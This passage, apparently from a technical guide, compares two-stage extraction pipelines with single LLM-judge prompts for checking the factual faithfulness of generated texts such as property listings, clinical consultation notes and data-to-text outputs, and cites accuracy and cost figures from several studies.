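For many short texts with a few definite fields, such as property listings, two stages are the better choice. They cost little more than a single judge, and rules make the comparison repeatable. If an agency later raises the tolerance for floor area from 2 to 5 per cent, a program can rescore every old listing from the stored values in seconds, without calling a model again. The *RadMatch* team used its stored records in this way to compare different definitions of its score.

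Long texts with open content, such as a summary of a consultation, are harder to fit into a schema. For these texts, a single call that lists the source's facts and checks each one against the text is a good starting point. Finding unsupported additions takes a second call that starts from the claims in the text. In Zhang's test on ASQA, combining both directions in one prompt lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80 per cent, from 93 per cent when the prompt listed only the reference's claims, and used a third more tokens.

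The two-stage pipeline is better suited to cases where a mistake could harm someone, because reviewers need to know which fact is wrong and where the evidence is. Adding a single judge prompt costs little and can still catch errors the pipeline misses. In the clinical study, the prompt flagged a flawed note in 77 of the 112 consultations, the pipeline in 59, and at least one of the two in 84. Using the prompt as a first filter and running the pipeline only on flagged notes would save money but miss the seven consultations that only the pipeline caught. In 25 of the prompt's 77 consultations, the pipeline flagged nothing, so a person would have to look for the missing fact.

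A single judge is often enough for a quick comparison of text generation systems, especially across subjects that would each need a new schema. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) compared small models on weather forecasts, ice hockey reports, phone descriptions, chart captions and descriptions of Wikidata entries. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked errors using a fixed list of error types, and people checked a sample.

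They also measured how much of the source each text covered. This was sensible, because a writing model trained on restaurant descriptions had competitive error counts in some of the simpler subjects but covered much less of the data.
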